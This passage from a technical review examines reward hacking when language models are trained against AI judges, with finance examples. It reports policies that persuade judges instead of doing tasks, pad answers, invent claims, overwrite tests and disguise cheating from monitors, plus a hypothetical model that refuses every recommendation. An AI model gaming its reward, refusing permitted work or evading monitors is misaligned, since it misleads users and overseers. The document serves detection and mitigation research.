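Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings peaked and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and giving the judge a rubric did not prevent it either. In this case, the gap between the training judge's scores and gpt-oss-120b's exposed the gaming.

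The Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge learned to stop doing the requested task and instead write text that persuaded the judge to approve of the response. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, because both the training judge's scores and gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's highly rated outputs, they found that it consistently used this tactic. The stronger judge still failed to detect it after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

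The tactic also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The tactic was less successful on a set of harder prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, the policies learned to exploit the training judge without earning high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The smaller judges may therefore have picked up weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b, which later graded the policies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning the judges imitated did not come from GPT-4.1.

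The policies trained on the largest judge without reasoning and on the best reasoning judge behaved very differently, but an agreement test before training would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the first judge scored 87.8 and the second scored 89.3.

A second judge's approval therefore does not prove that a policy's answers are good, even when the second judge is the stronger model. A financial advice model trained on a judge's reward might learn to decline every request for a recommendation and cite suitability rules. Several judges could approve of this caution, but a client would notice immediately that the model had given no advice.

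### What carries over to finance

Larger models and judges with references have produced similar patterns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at 0.726, then declined while the reward kept rising. Training on true correctness reached 0.773. Unlike Wang's policies, this one first learned something useful from its judge, but knowing when to stop training would require an answer key.

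The judges in these experiments had no reference answer, whereas Fin-R1's judge did. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a weak judge can be gamed even when it has a reference. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the true answer to each school mathematics problem and scored responses from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply after the policy's accuracy had peaked, as the policy filled its output with brackets and web-page tags. A penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the worst of this. Wang used no such penalty, so some of Wang's results may overstate the gaming that a more conservative training recipe would produce, but Liu and colleagues still saw gaming when they added one.

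The damage also depends on how many wrong answers the policy writes. Zhou points out that the judge's pass rate can't exceed true accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the 4-billion-parameter policy reasoned normally, it started at an accuracy of 0.84 on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09. A capable policy may have similarly little room to mislead its judge on routine questions about company filings, but much more on questions such as why a margin fell or which stock to buy.

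None of these training runs used a 2026 frontier model as the judge. Wang's results suggest that such a judge would take longer to fool, and Trade-R1 and Fin-R1 already use judges much stronger than Wang's. But Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy fooled a model many times its size, so even a judge far more capable than the policy may be fooled.

There is little direct evidence from finance. The main documented case is still from Sun and colleagues, who found that coherence dropped on losing trades when they multiplied returns by the similarity score. The formula created the incentive for this drop, and the judge's scores showed it. If a policy deceived the judge, the scores would not reveal it, and developers could easily miss it because stock picks have no answer key.

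### Why a good rationale need not be the reason

A judge sees only what the policy writes, even if the judge never misreads a sentence. The policy may choose a stock because of a general tendency, such as favoring retailers with rising sales, and then write a case for it. The judge can check whether the text supports the choice, but it cannot tell from the text whether the policy would have made the same choice without the evidence cited.

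Suppose a briefing contains four facts about a fictional retailer, Marlow. Its sales rose 12%, it opened 40 stores, its operating margin fell from 6% to 3%, and it has a $300 million loan due in four months but only $80 million in cash. The policy recommends buying the shares because sales are up and the new stores show growing demand, which should lift profits.

Marlow's operating profit fell by 44%, although both facts the policy cites are true and growing demand often lifts profits. A year ago, Marlow earned $6 on every $100 of sales. For each of those $100, it now sells $112 and earns 3% of that, or $3.36. The policy also leaves out the loan, which may matter more than anything else in the briefing.

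The table shows scores that a judge like Trade-R1's could plausibly give this rationale and a more candid one that mentions the margin and the loan but still recommends the shares.

| | One-sided rationale | Franker rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decision follows from the reasoning | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Decision fits the evidence | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
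| Asymmetric reward if the stock gains 4% | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Asymmetric reward if the stock loses 4% | −0.044 | −0.048 |

The one-sided rationale gets a higher reward whether the trade makes or loses money, so training would reinforce the omission. A careful judge who sees the whole briefing should give it a lower third score. But the way Trade-R1 selects passages could keep the judge from seeing the passages about the margin and the loan. Selecting the evidence without reference to the rationale would prevent this.

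*Loyal Agents (2026)* documents both halves of this problem in agents that advise a client while another party tries to mislead them. In one setting, the agents' main error was reading the evidence correctly but drawing a conclusion it did not support. A metric for whether each claim had support did not detect these errors. Training raised that metric to 90–99%, partly because the agents made fewer weakly supported claims.

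A judge's skill at spotting errors may also be a poor predictor of its skill at spotting omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests the two separately, by inserting faulty steps into some chains of reasoning and deleting steps from others, and finds that the ranking of judges depends on the task. A financial audit should likewise include rationales whose only fault is an omission, although leaving out contrary evidence is different from leaving out a reasoning step.

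### Removing and reversing the evidence

A developer can test whether the cited evidence affects the decision by changing the briefing and running the policy again. Marlow's case needs at least four versions of the briefing besides the original.

| Change to the briefing | Expected result if the purchase depends on the cited evidence |
|---|---|
| Reword the passages on sales and stores | Just as many purchases |
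| Remove an unrelated passage of similar length | Just as many purchases |
| Remove the passages on sales and stores | Fewer purchases |
| Turn the 12% rise in sales into a 12% fall, and the 40 openings into closures | Far fewer purchases |

The first two changes show how much the decision varies when nothing relevant has changed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) used the same logic to test agents that answer factual questions. Its agent gave a suitable response after 92% of paraphrases, but after 69% of edits that changed the meaning. A test with paraphrases alone would have made the agent look much more responsive to evidence than it was.

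Repeated sampling is essential because the difference measured on a single briefing is noisy. If the policy buys Marlow in 16 of 20 attempts with the original briefing and in 15 of 20 without the cited passages, the difference is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 points. Averaging over 200 briefings with similar variation reduces the standard error to about one point.

The rationale may still be true if the decision doesn't change. The briefing might repeat the sales figure elsewhere, or the policy might have two good reasons, either of them sufficient. The developer should therefore remove every passage that carries the cited information. If the policy still buys Marlow and gives a new, equally confident rationale, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

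Language models that trade stocks often give news as their reason. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) used a second model to label the agents' explanations and found that they cited news more often than prices or existing holdings. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) varied the news given to agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents traded through three periods of the US market with company names and dates hidden. Some runs included headlines, some had none, and some attached headlines to the wrong companies.

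The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Removing the headlines changed their returns by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7), so the headlines did not measurably improve returns. They could still have affected the decisions, because different trades can earn the same return. Without headlines, the GPT agent held 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, and the Gemini agent held 6.4 points less.

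Sales after bad news test this more directly. The agents sold 31.4% of holdings with recent bad news when they could see the headlines and 31.2% when the headlines were hidden. They were apparently responding to the stocks' prices, so an explanation that blamed the bad headline would probably have been wrong, even though it would have been plausible and well sourced. Nobody had trained these agents on a judge's scores, so the problem can arise without a judge.

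For comparison, *TRACE* (2026) describes a stock-prediction system that links each forecast to a path through a graph of companies, events and news. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers hid the news or a key link on the path in a growing share of cases. We would expect this if the forecasts depended on the cited evidence, though a system built to predict from such paths is less able than a language model to ignore them.

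A decision can also depend on the evidence without depending on the written reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts of models trained to forecast world events, then compared the forecasts and reasoning before and after. The stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between samples.

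That share is approximate. Each probability was an average of three samples, so some of the movements may have been noise, and the researchers measured changes in reasoning by similarity of wording. A second experiment supports their interpretation. They made a larger forecaster answer without reasoning, and on 67% of the test questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. A developer can run this test on a stock picker by comparing its immediate picks with those it makes after writing out its reasoning.

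### Whether rewarding the reasoning makes it less faithful

Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasters learned from whether their answers were correct, not from a judge's view of their reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on correctness in general, which can improve accuracy without making answers depend more on the reasoning. So replacing the judge with a reward based only on outcomes doesn't solve the problem of unfaithful reasoning.

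Rewards for reasoning can also fail. *RFEval* (2026) compares versions of the same models after different kinds of training and finds that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. It also applies an existing reward for reasoning steps to outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The average reward was slightly higher when the reasoning and the answer took different positions, so training a policy on that reward would not encourage them to agree.

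*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained reward models, which score other models' outputs, to give sound reasons for their verdicts. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the scores for the models' reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below those of models also rewarded for their reasons. DeepSeek R1, a language model, assigned these scores, so the higher ones could partly reflect better writing.

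The more promising approach is to reward the answer's dependence on the reasoning. In the study of outcome rewards, adding a reward for how much the reasoning affected the answer made the reasoning more faithful, as did fine-tuning on a small set of expert examples. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changed training so that information about the answer had to pass through the written reasoning, which made shortcuts more visible in the text in arithmetic, code repair and mathematics. A financial version could reward a policy for changing its pick when the cited evidence changes, a reward that a persuasive paragraph alone could not earn.

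Researchers could isolate the judge's effect by training the same policy with and without a reward for its rationale, then removing the evidence and comparing how often each version changes its picks. None of these experiments does this, but Trade-R1's returns-only and asymmetric policies would suit the test. If removing the cited news changed the asymmetric policy's picks more often than the returns-only policy's, the judge would have made its decisions more dependent on evidence. If both policies kept their picks equally often, the judge would have improved the explanations without changing how the policy chose its stocks.

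## Tracking and limiting gaming during training

A developer who tests a policy only after training may learn too late that it has been gaming the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the training judge with stronger judges throughout training.

The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded Qwen's answers to 300 held-out questions with the same rubrics. Neither this experiment nor the tests of remedies below involved financial tasks, so the financial examples only illustrate the mechanisms.

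### The exploitation rate

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a rubric for an earnings summary has ten criteria of equal weight.

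| Criteria | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 | Role in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Met | Met | 3 | None |
| 3 | Met | Met | 0 | None |
| 4 | Met | Not met | 0 | None |
| 5, 6 | Not met | Met | 3 | New |
| 7 | Not met | Met | 1 | New |
| 8, 9 | Not met | Met | 0 | New and incorrect |
| 10 | Not met | Not met | 0 | None |

The whole panel rejects two of the five new criteria (8 and 9), so the rate is 40%. A majority vote would also count criterion 7 as incorrect, which would raise the rate to 60%. If criteria 8 and 9 had three times the weight of the others, the rate would be 6/9, or 67%. The training judge's score has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, although the panel agrees on only four criteria.

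| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting levels mostly reflect how inaccurate the judge already was. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, according to the panel's majority verdict. The increase is better evidence of gaming, but it could also occur because a policy probably meets the easy criteria first, after which errors make up a larger share of newly credited criteria.

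The policy's true quality fell later in training, whereas it should have levelled off if the policy had only run out of easy criteria. In medicine, training with the weak judge raised the panel's score from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but the score slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. That fall erased about a fifth of the gain, although the paper puts the loss at 25%. The weak judge still produced a net improvement on HealthBench, but the strong judge brought the score to 0.316.

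Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

It is less clear how many of the strong judge's apparent errors are real, because the panel may be wrong when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the medical experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails) of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members.

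### Where the undeserved credit comes from

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 incorrect credits into three types. The examples below return to the fictional retailer Marlow, whose margin had halved and whose loan was much larger than its cash.

| Type | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | States that the margin fell from 6% to 3% and that operating profit fell too | Gives both margins but never mentions profit |
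| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | States that Marlow can't repay its loan from cash | Lists the $300 million loan and $80 million in cash without drawing a conclusion |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | States that the loan falls due in four months | Says that Marlow has considerable debt |

The prompt already instructed the judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so repeating the instruction would probably achieve little. Splitting the first criterion into two would prevent that error. For the other types of error, the developer could require the judge to quote the sentence that earns the credit and have a program check that the sentence appears in the answer. A person could then quickly see whether the sentence makes the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test these changes.

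The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. A sample of errors from early in a run should therefore be a good guide to the types that occur later.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, a measure that needs no judge and compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

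The developer adds the rubric to the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes the probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with the question alone:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap is −0.4, so the rubric makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. If later training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the one with the rubric unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1 and the factor falls to about 1.1, which means the policy now writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

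If a policy is learning to exploit the judge's errors, its ordinary answers should stop moving towards the answers it writes when it has the rubric. This check is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the panel gave them 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training, compared with at most 0.38 for answers written without the rubric.

The gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score in all four main runs. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then stalled or reversed. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The difference in quality was modest, but stopping earlier also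 saves compute.

The measure would be harder to use for a stock picker like Trade-R1's. If the rubric requires only that the decision follow from the evidence, adding the rubric may hardly change what the policy writes, so the gap would start near zero and have little room to close. The measure also can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

### When the rubric omits the fault

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

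| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. The rubrics are a likely cause, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults.

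The judges' preference for the original model may partly come from their instructions. Although they supposedly had no rubric, they had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the two models. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, most of the panel preferred the original on only 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. The reversal therefore holds for these judges, but its size depends on the questions and probably on the instructions.

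A financial rubric could easily have the same imbalance. If a summary earns points for covering revenue, margins, debt and risks, the model can raise its score by writing a paragraph on each, even if it has to invent a hedging policy for the one on risks. Intuit's eleventh criterion at least penalises one kind of fault, by setting the score to zero for seriously harmful advice.

### Stronger judges, panels and rules

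A stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it reduced the fall in overall quality, rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A stronger judge can be much more expensive, however. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because Sonnet cost 20 times as much per input token.

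Several judges can share errors, as Zhou found with a panel of three small models. Mahmoud and colleagues' frontier panel may have the same problem. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, and requiring all three to reject a criterion matched the medical experts no better than Claude Opus 4.6 did alone (80.5 versus 80.9). If the judges' errors had been independent, combining their verdicts should have helped. Some of the disagreement with the experts may come from the experts' own mistakes.

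When a policy learns to exploit one judge's errors, other judges can make the same errors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a programming policy supervised by one language model. That model's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Using three judges as the reward instead of one would triple the number of judge calls but give less than three times the protection.

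A rule-based gate needs less compute. For example, a program could set the reward to zero if an answer contains a figure that neither appears in the accounts nor follows from them. Suppose the judge gives four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first contains an invented figure. Without the gate, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so GRPO reinforces the answer with the invented figure most strongly. With the gate, the advantages are −1.69, 0.88, 0.56 and 0.24.

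However, the gate's zero widens the spread of rewards, which shrinks the difference in advantage between the answers scoring 0.8 and 0.6 from 1.79 to 0.64. The policy therefore learns less about quality while violations are common. None of these studies measured how much a gate reduces gaming.

### Dropping and repairing criteria

Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra judge calls.

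Randomly leaving out rubric criteria might help because it makes the reward for a shortcut that satisfies one important criterion less reliable than the reward for a broadly better answer. Suppose two answers each score six points above their group's average on the full rubric. One gets its lead from a single six-point criterion, the other from six one-point criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average three points. But the first lead is always six or zero, a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1.22. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this explanation as intuition, not an established mechanism.

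The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while its scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The corresponding drop in science was almost 22 points from the peak.

| Policy | Average, steps 400–600: full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
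|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The gains in medicine are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one run. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, the second run averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run with the full rubric. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine also did slightly worse than dropping none. The gains of six to seven points for the largest science policy are more convincing. Its score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, so dropout reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

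Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears in only one step in eight. *Block dropout* removes similar criteria together, so the requirement would disappear in half the steps. Block dropout raised the average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs.

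A financial developer should exempt any criterion that guards against serious harm. Trade-R1 has only three scores, which is too few for this approach, because Yang, Guo and colleagues always kept at least three criteria.

Dropout doesn't fix omissions in the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to repair them before training begins. One language model writes a deliberately flawed answer that meets every criterion, a quality judge confirms that the flaw is serious, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, an answer could attribute a falling margin to an invented strike and still meet the criterion "explains why the margin fell". The revised criterion would name the cause given in the company's report.

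The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

Policies trained with these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative and 28.9% before training. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward and GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so a shared preference could explain part of the gain. The researchers did not track exploitation during training and call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

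Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but only has to be done once. That would take little compute for a single rubric like Intuit's, but more for thousands of questions with their own criteria. A finance professional should also check the repairs, because if the quality judge gets an accounting rule wrong, the error could become part of the reward.

### Penalties, early stopping and monitors

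Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to limit drift from the starting model, but gaming still occurred. They did not vary the coefficient, so their experiment can't show whether a larger penalty would have helped.

Penalising length might also reduce gaming. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. Intuit's system includes both a length term and a KL penalty, but none of the studies here isolates the effect of penalising length. A length penalty would discourage padding, but it might also discourage the model from warning about Marlow's loan. It would have helped little in Wang's mathematics experiments, where the wrong answers that the judge accepted were usually shorter than those it rejected.

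Early stopping may work as well as dropout. For Yang, Guo and colleagues' largest medical policy, the best checkpoint trained on the full rubric, from around step 240, scored 31.2%, compared with 31.5% for the best checkpoint trained with half the criteria dropped. The difference was larger in science, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. Early stopping requires regular checks with a stronger judge or the self-internalization gap. It also requires saved checkpoints, because a developer can recognise a peak only after the score has fallen.

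Finding the peak also costs money. Suppose a run produces 256 answers per step, and every 25 steps three stronger judges each grade 300 held-out answers, at 20 times the training judge's price per grading. The training judge scores 6,400 answers between checks, while the panel's 900 gradings cost as much as 18,000 of its scores. Using one stronger judge and 100 answers would cut this to the equivalent of 2,000 scores, adding about 31% to the cost of judging. If changes in score on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean change over 100 answers has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is precise enough to detect the collapse in science but only barely the three-point decline in medicine.

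Developers can try to prevent gaming with a monitor, a separate model that checks the policy's answers for signs of cheating. They then penalise or discard the answers it flags. Wong and colleagues tested monitors on a 4-billion-parameter policy in three tasks, with ten runs for each condition. In the programming task, the policy could cheat by overwriting the tests.

Simple penalties mostly failed there. With a language model as the monitor, the policy learned to make its cheating look innocent. For instance, 29% of its cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. Simulated monitors that made random errors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, which supports the distinction drawn at the start between random and exploitable errors.

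Penalties for cheating can be too weak or too strong. Small, infrequent penalties did not suppress cheating, but in the harshest setting, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers. Using easier problems reduced cheating because the policy could earn more reward without it. With no monitor, the policy learned to cheat in all runs on hard problems and in 60% of runs on easier problems.

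Biography writing is the task closest to financial reporting. The reward favoured detail, accuracy and quality, and the policy learned to add many claims, including false ones. A basic language-model monitor did nothing to stop this. A more capable monitor with a lower threshold for flagging answers, combined with easier subjects, reduced the rate of such answers by 86.2 percentage points. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. In finance, a low threshold could also penalise sound but unusual recommendations.

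### Planting a bias to test the alarm

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm went off in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to solve this problem. It adds a known bias to the judge:

reward = judge's normal score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature

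They tested four features (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set format) on two kinds of task, instruction following and medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. By their measure, gaming began as early as step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following.

The policy generally found a bias sooner if the feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between this association and the step at which the policy found the bias was about −0.83. Self-praise was the most damaging feature. On medical questions, the policy scored 36.1 after training with that bias, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 42.8 before training.

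Wang, Hao and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs without the normal scores or any mention of the bias. The agent compared answers from early and late in training, suggested what shortcut the model might be using, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The agent detected gaming in all six runs and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the researchers' estimate. Monitors that examined each step separately missed gaming in three of the six runs.

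Each run had a single planted bias, which made these cases easier. The main comparison includes only runs with gaming, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. A financial developer could test its monitoring by adding a reward bonus for a harmless phrase, such as "our rigorous analysis", in a short trial run. If the monitoring misses the phrase as it spreads, it is unlikely to catch subtler gaming. A second trial without the bonus would show how often the monitoring raises a false alarm.

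### Warning signs for a financial run

The intervals of 20 to 25 steps below follow the studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang, Guo and colleagues. The other intervals are reasonable starting points that nobody has tested in finance. The held-out prompts should stay the same throughout the run, so that a change in prompt difficulty does not look like a change in the policy.

| What to log | How often | Pattern | What it probably means |
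|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge of another model family | Every 20–25 steps | The first rises while the second falls | The policy is gaming the training judge; return to the checkpoint where the second score peaked |
| Exploitation rate | Every 25 steps | Rises from its starting level | More of the new credit comes from the judge's errors |
| Self-internalization gap, if each prompt has a detailed rubric | Every 25 steps | Stops closing or widens again | The policy is no longer learning what the rubric asks for |
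| Preference between the current and original policy, with and without the rubric | Every 100 steps | The trained policy wins only with the rubric | The rubric omits important faults |
| Share of figures that a program can't trace to the evidence | Every step | Rises along with the reward | The judge is rewarding invented precision |
| Answer length and share of answers that reach the length limit | Every step | Both rise while the stronger judge's score is flat | The policy is padding its answers |
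| Variety of wording and entropy (how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next words) | Every step, averaged over 50 | Both fall and the same headings recur | The policy has settled on a template |
| Spread of the judge's scores within each group | Every step | Shrinks towards the judge's noise | The judge can no longer rank the answers |
| Similarity scores on profitable and losing trades | Every 25 steps, once returns are known | Drops mainly on losing trades | The reward formula may favour incoherent explanations of losses |
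| A random sample of 50 answers, read by a finance professional | Every 100 steps and after any other alarm | The same tactic appears in many highly scored answers | The automated judges may share a blind spot |

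## Checking the trained policy without the judge

Monitoring can reveal gaming, but a training run with no signs of gaming may still not improve the policy's financial decisions. Ben Shoham and colleagues checked their Intuit advice model against changes in gross profit at businesses that had taken the kind of action the model recommends. The judge had no access to this data.

### The Intuit advice model

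The policy is Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Along with each recommendation, it writes its reasoning and a quantified expected impact.

The judge is Claude Opus 4.5. Besides the safety gate, which rules out advice such as ending the business's main source of revenue, its rubric has ten quality criteria:

- It cites a number from the accounts.
- It names a specific supplier, account or line item.
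- The business can act on it immediately, without further analysis.
- Every stated fact comes from the accounts.
- It identifies a pattern or anomaly that isn't obvious.
- It acknowledges the main risk.
- It quantifies the expected impact.
- It bases that estimate on a figure in the accounts.
- It gets the direction of the impact right.
- It targets something large enough to affect gross profit.

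Most of these criteria concern how the policy supports and presents its advice, so it could meet more of them while recommending the same actions as before.

In early runs, the policy drifted from the starting model, which the KL penalty addressed, and its reasoning grew longer until its structured output broke down. The researchers responded by subtracting up to 0.2 from the reward for long reasoning and giving a fixed reward of −0.5 to any output that a program couldn't parse. An unparseable answer therefore gets a lower reward than a harmful one, which gets zero minus any length penalty. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its reward on held-out data, so the judge influenced the selection as well as the training.

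### Estimating the effect of each action

Nobody had followed the policy's advice, so the researchers had no results to observe. They estimated its likely effect from company records instead:

1. A separate language model matches each recommendation to one of 60 business actions, or to none of them.
2. For each action, the researchers compare businesses that took it with businesses that took a different action from the list. The outcome is gross profit growth over the year.
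3. A *propensity model* estimates from a business's accounts how likely it was to take the action. An *outcome model* predicts its profit growth with and without the action.
4. The researchers combine the two models to estimate the effect for each business in the records. They then average these estimates over groups of businesses with a similar propensity for the action, using ten groups per action and dropping those with too little data. Of the 60 actions, 49 had enough data to use.
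5. Each new recommendation receives the average effect of its group. The mean over all the recommendations is the policy's *estimated lift*.

The models are necessary because businesses don't choose actions at random. A shop that adds a product line may already have rising sales, so a simple comparison would overstate the new line's effect by including growth that would have happened anyway.

One way to adjust for this is to use the outcome model's predictions. Another is to give more weight to businesses that took an action they were unlikely to take, because each of them stands in for many similar businesses that didn't. A *doubly robust* estimator corrects the outcome model's predictions using their weighted errors. With enough data, it gives the right average if either the outcome model or the model used to set the weights is right, provided that the records contain every factor that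 affects both the choice of action and profits.

For one business, the estimate is

effect = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + *A*(*Y* − *m*₁)/*e* − (1 − *A*)(*Y* − *m*₀)/(1 − *e*)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are its predicted growth with and without the action, *Y* is its actual growth and *e* is its propensity. *A* is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if it didn't. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also calls this the augmented inverse propensity score weighting estimator.

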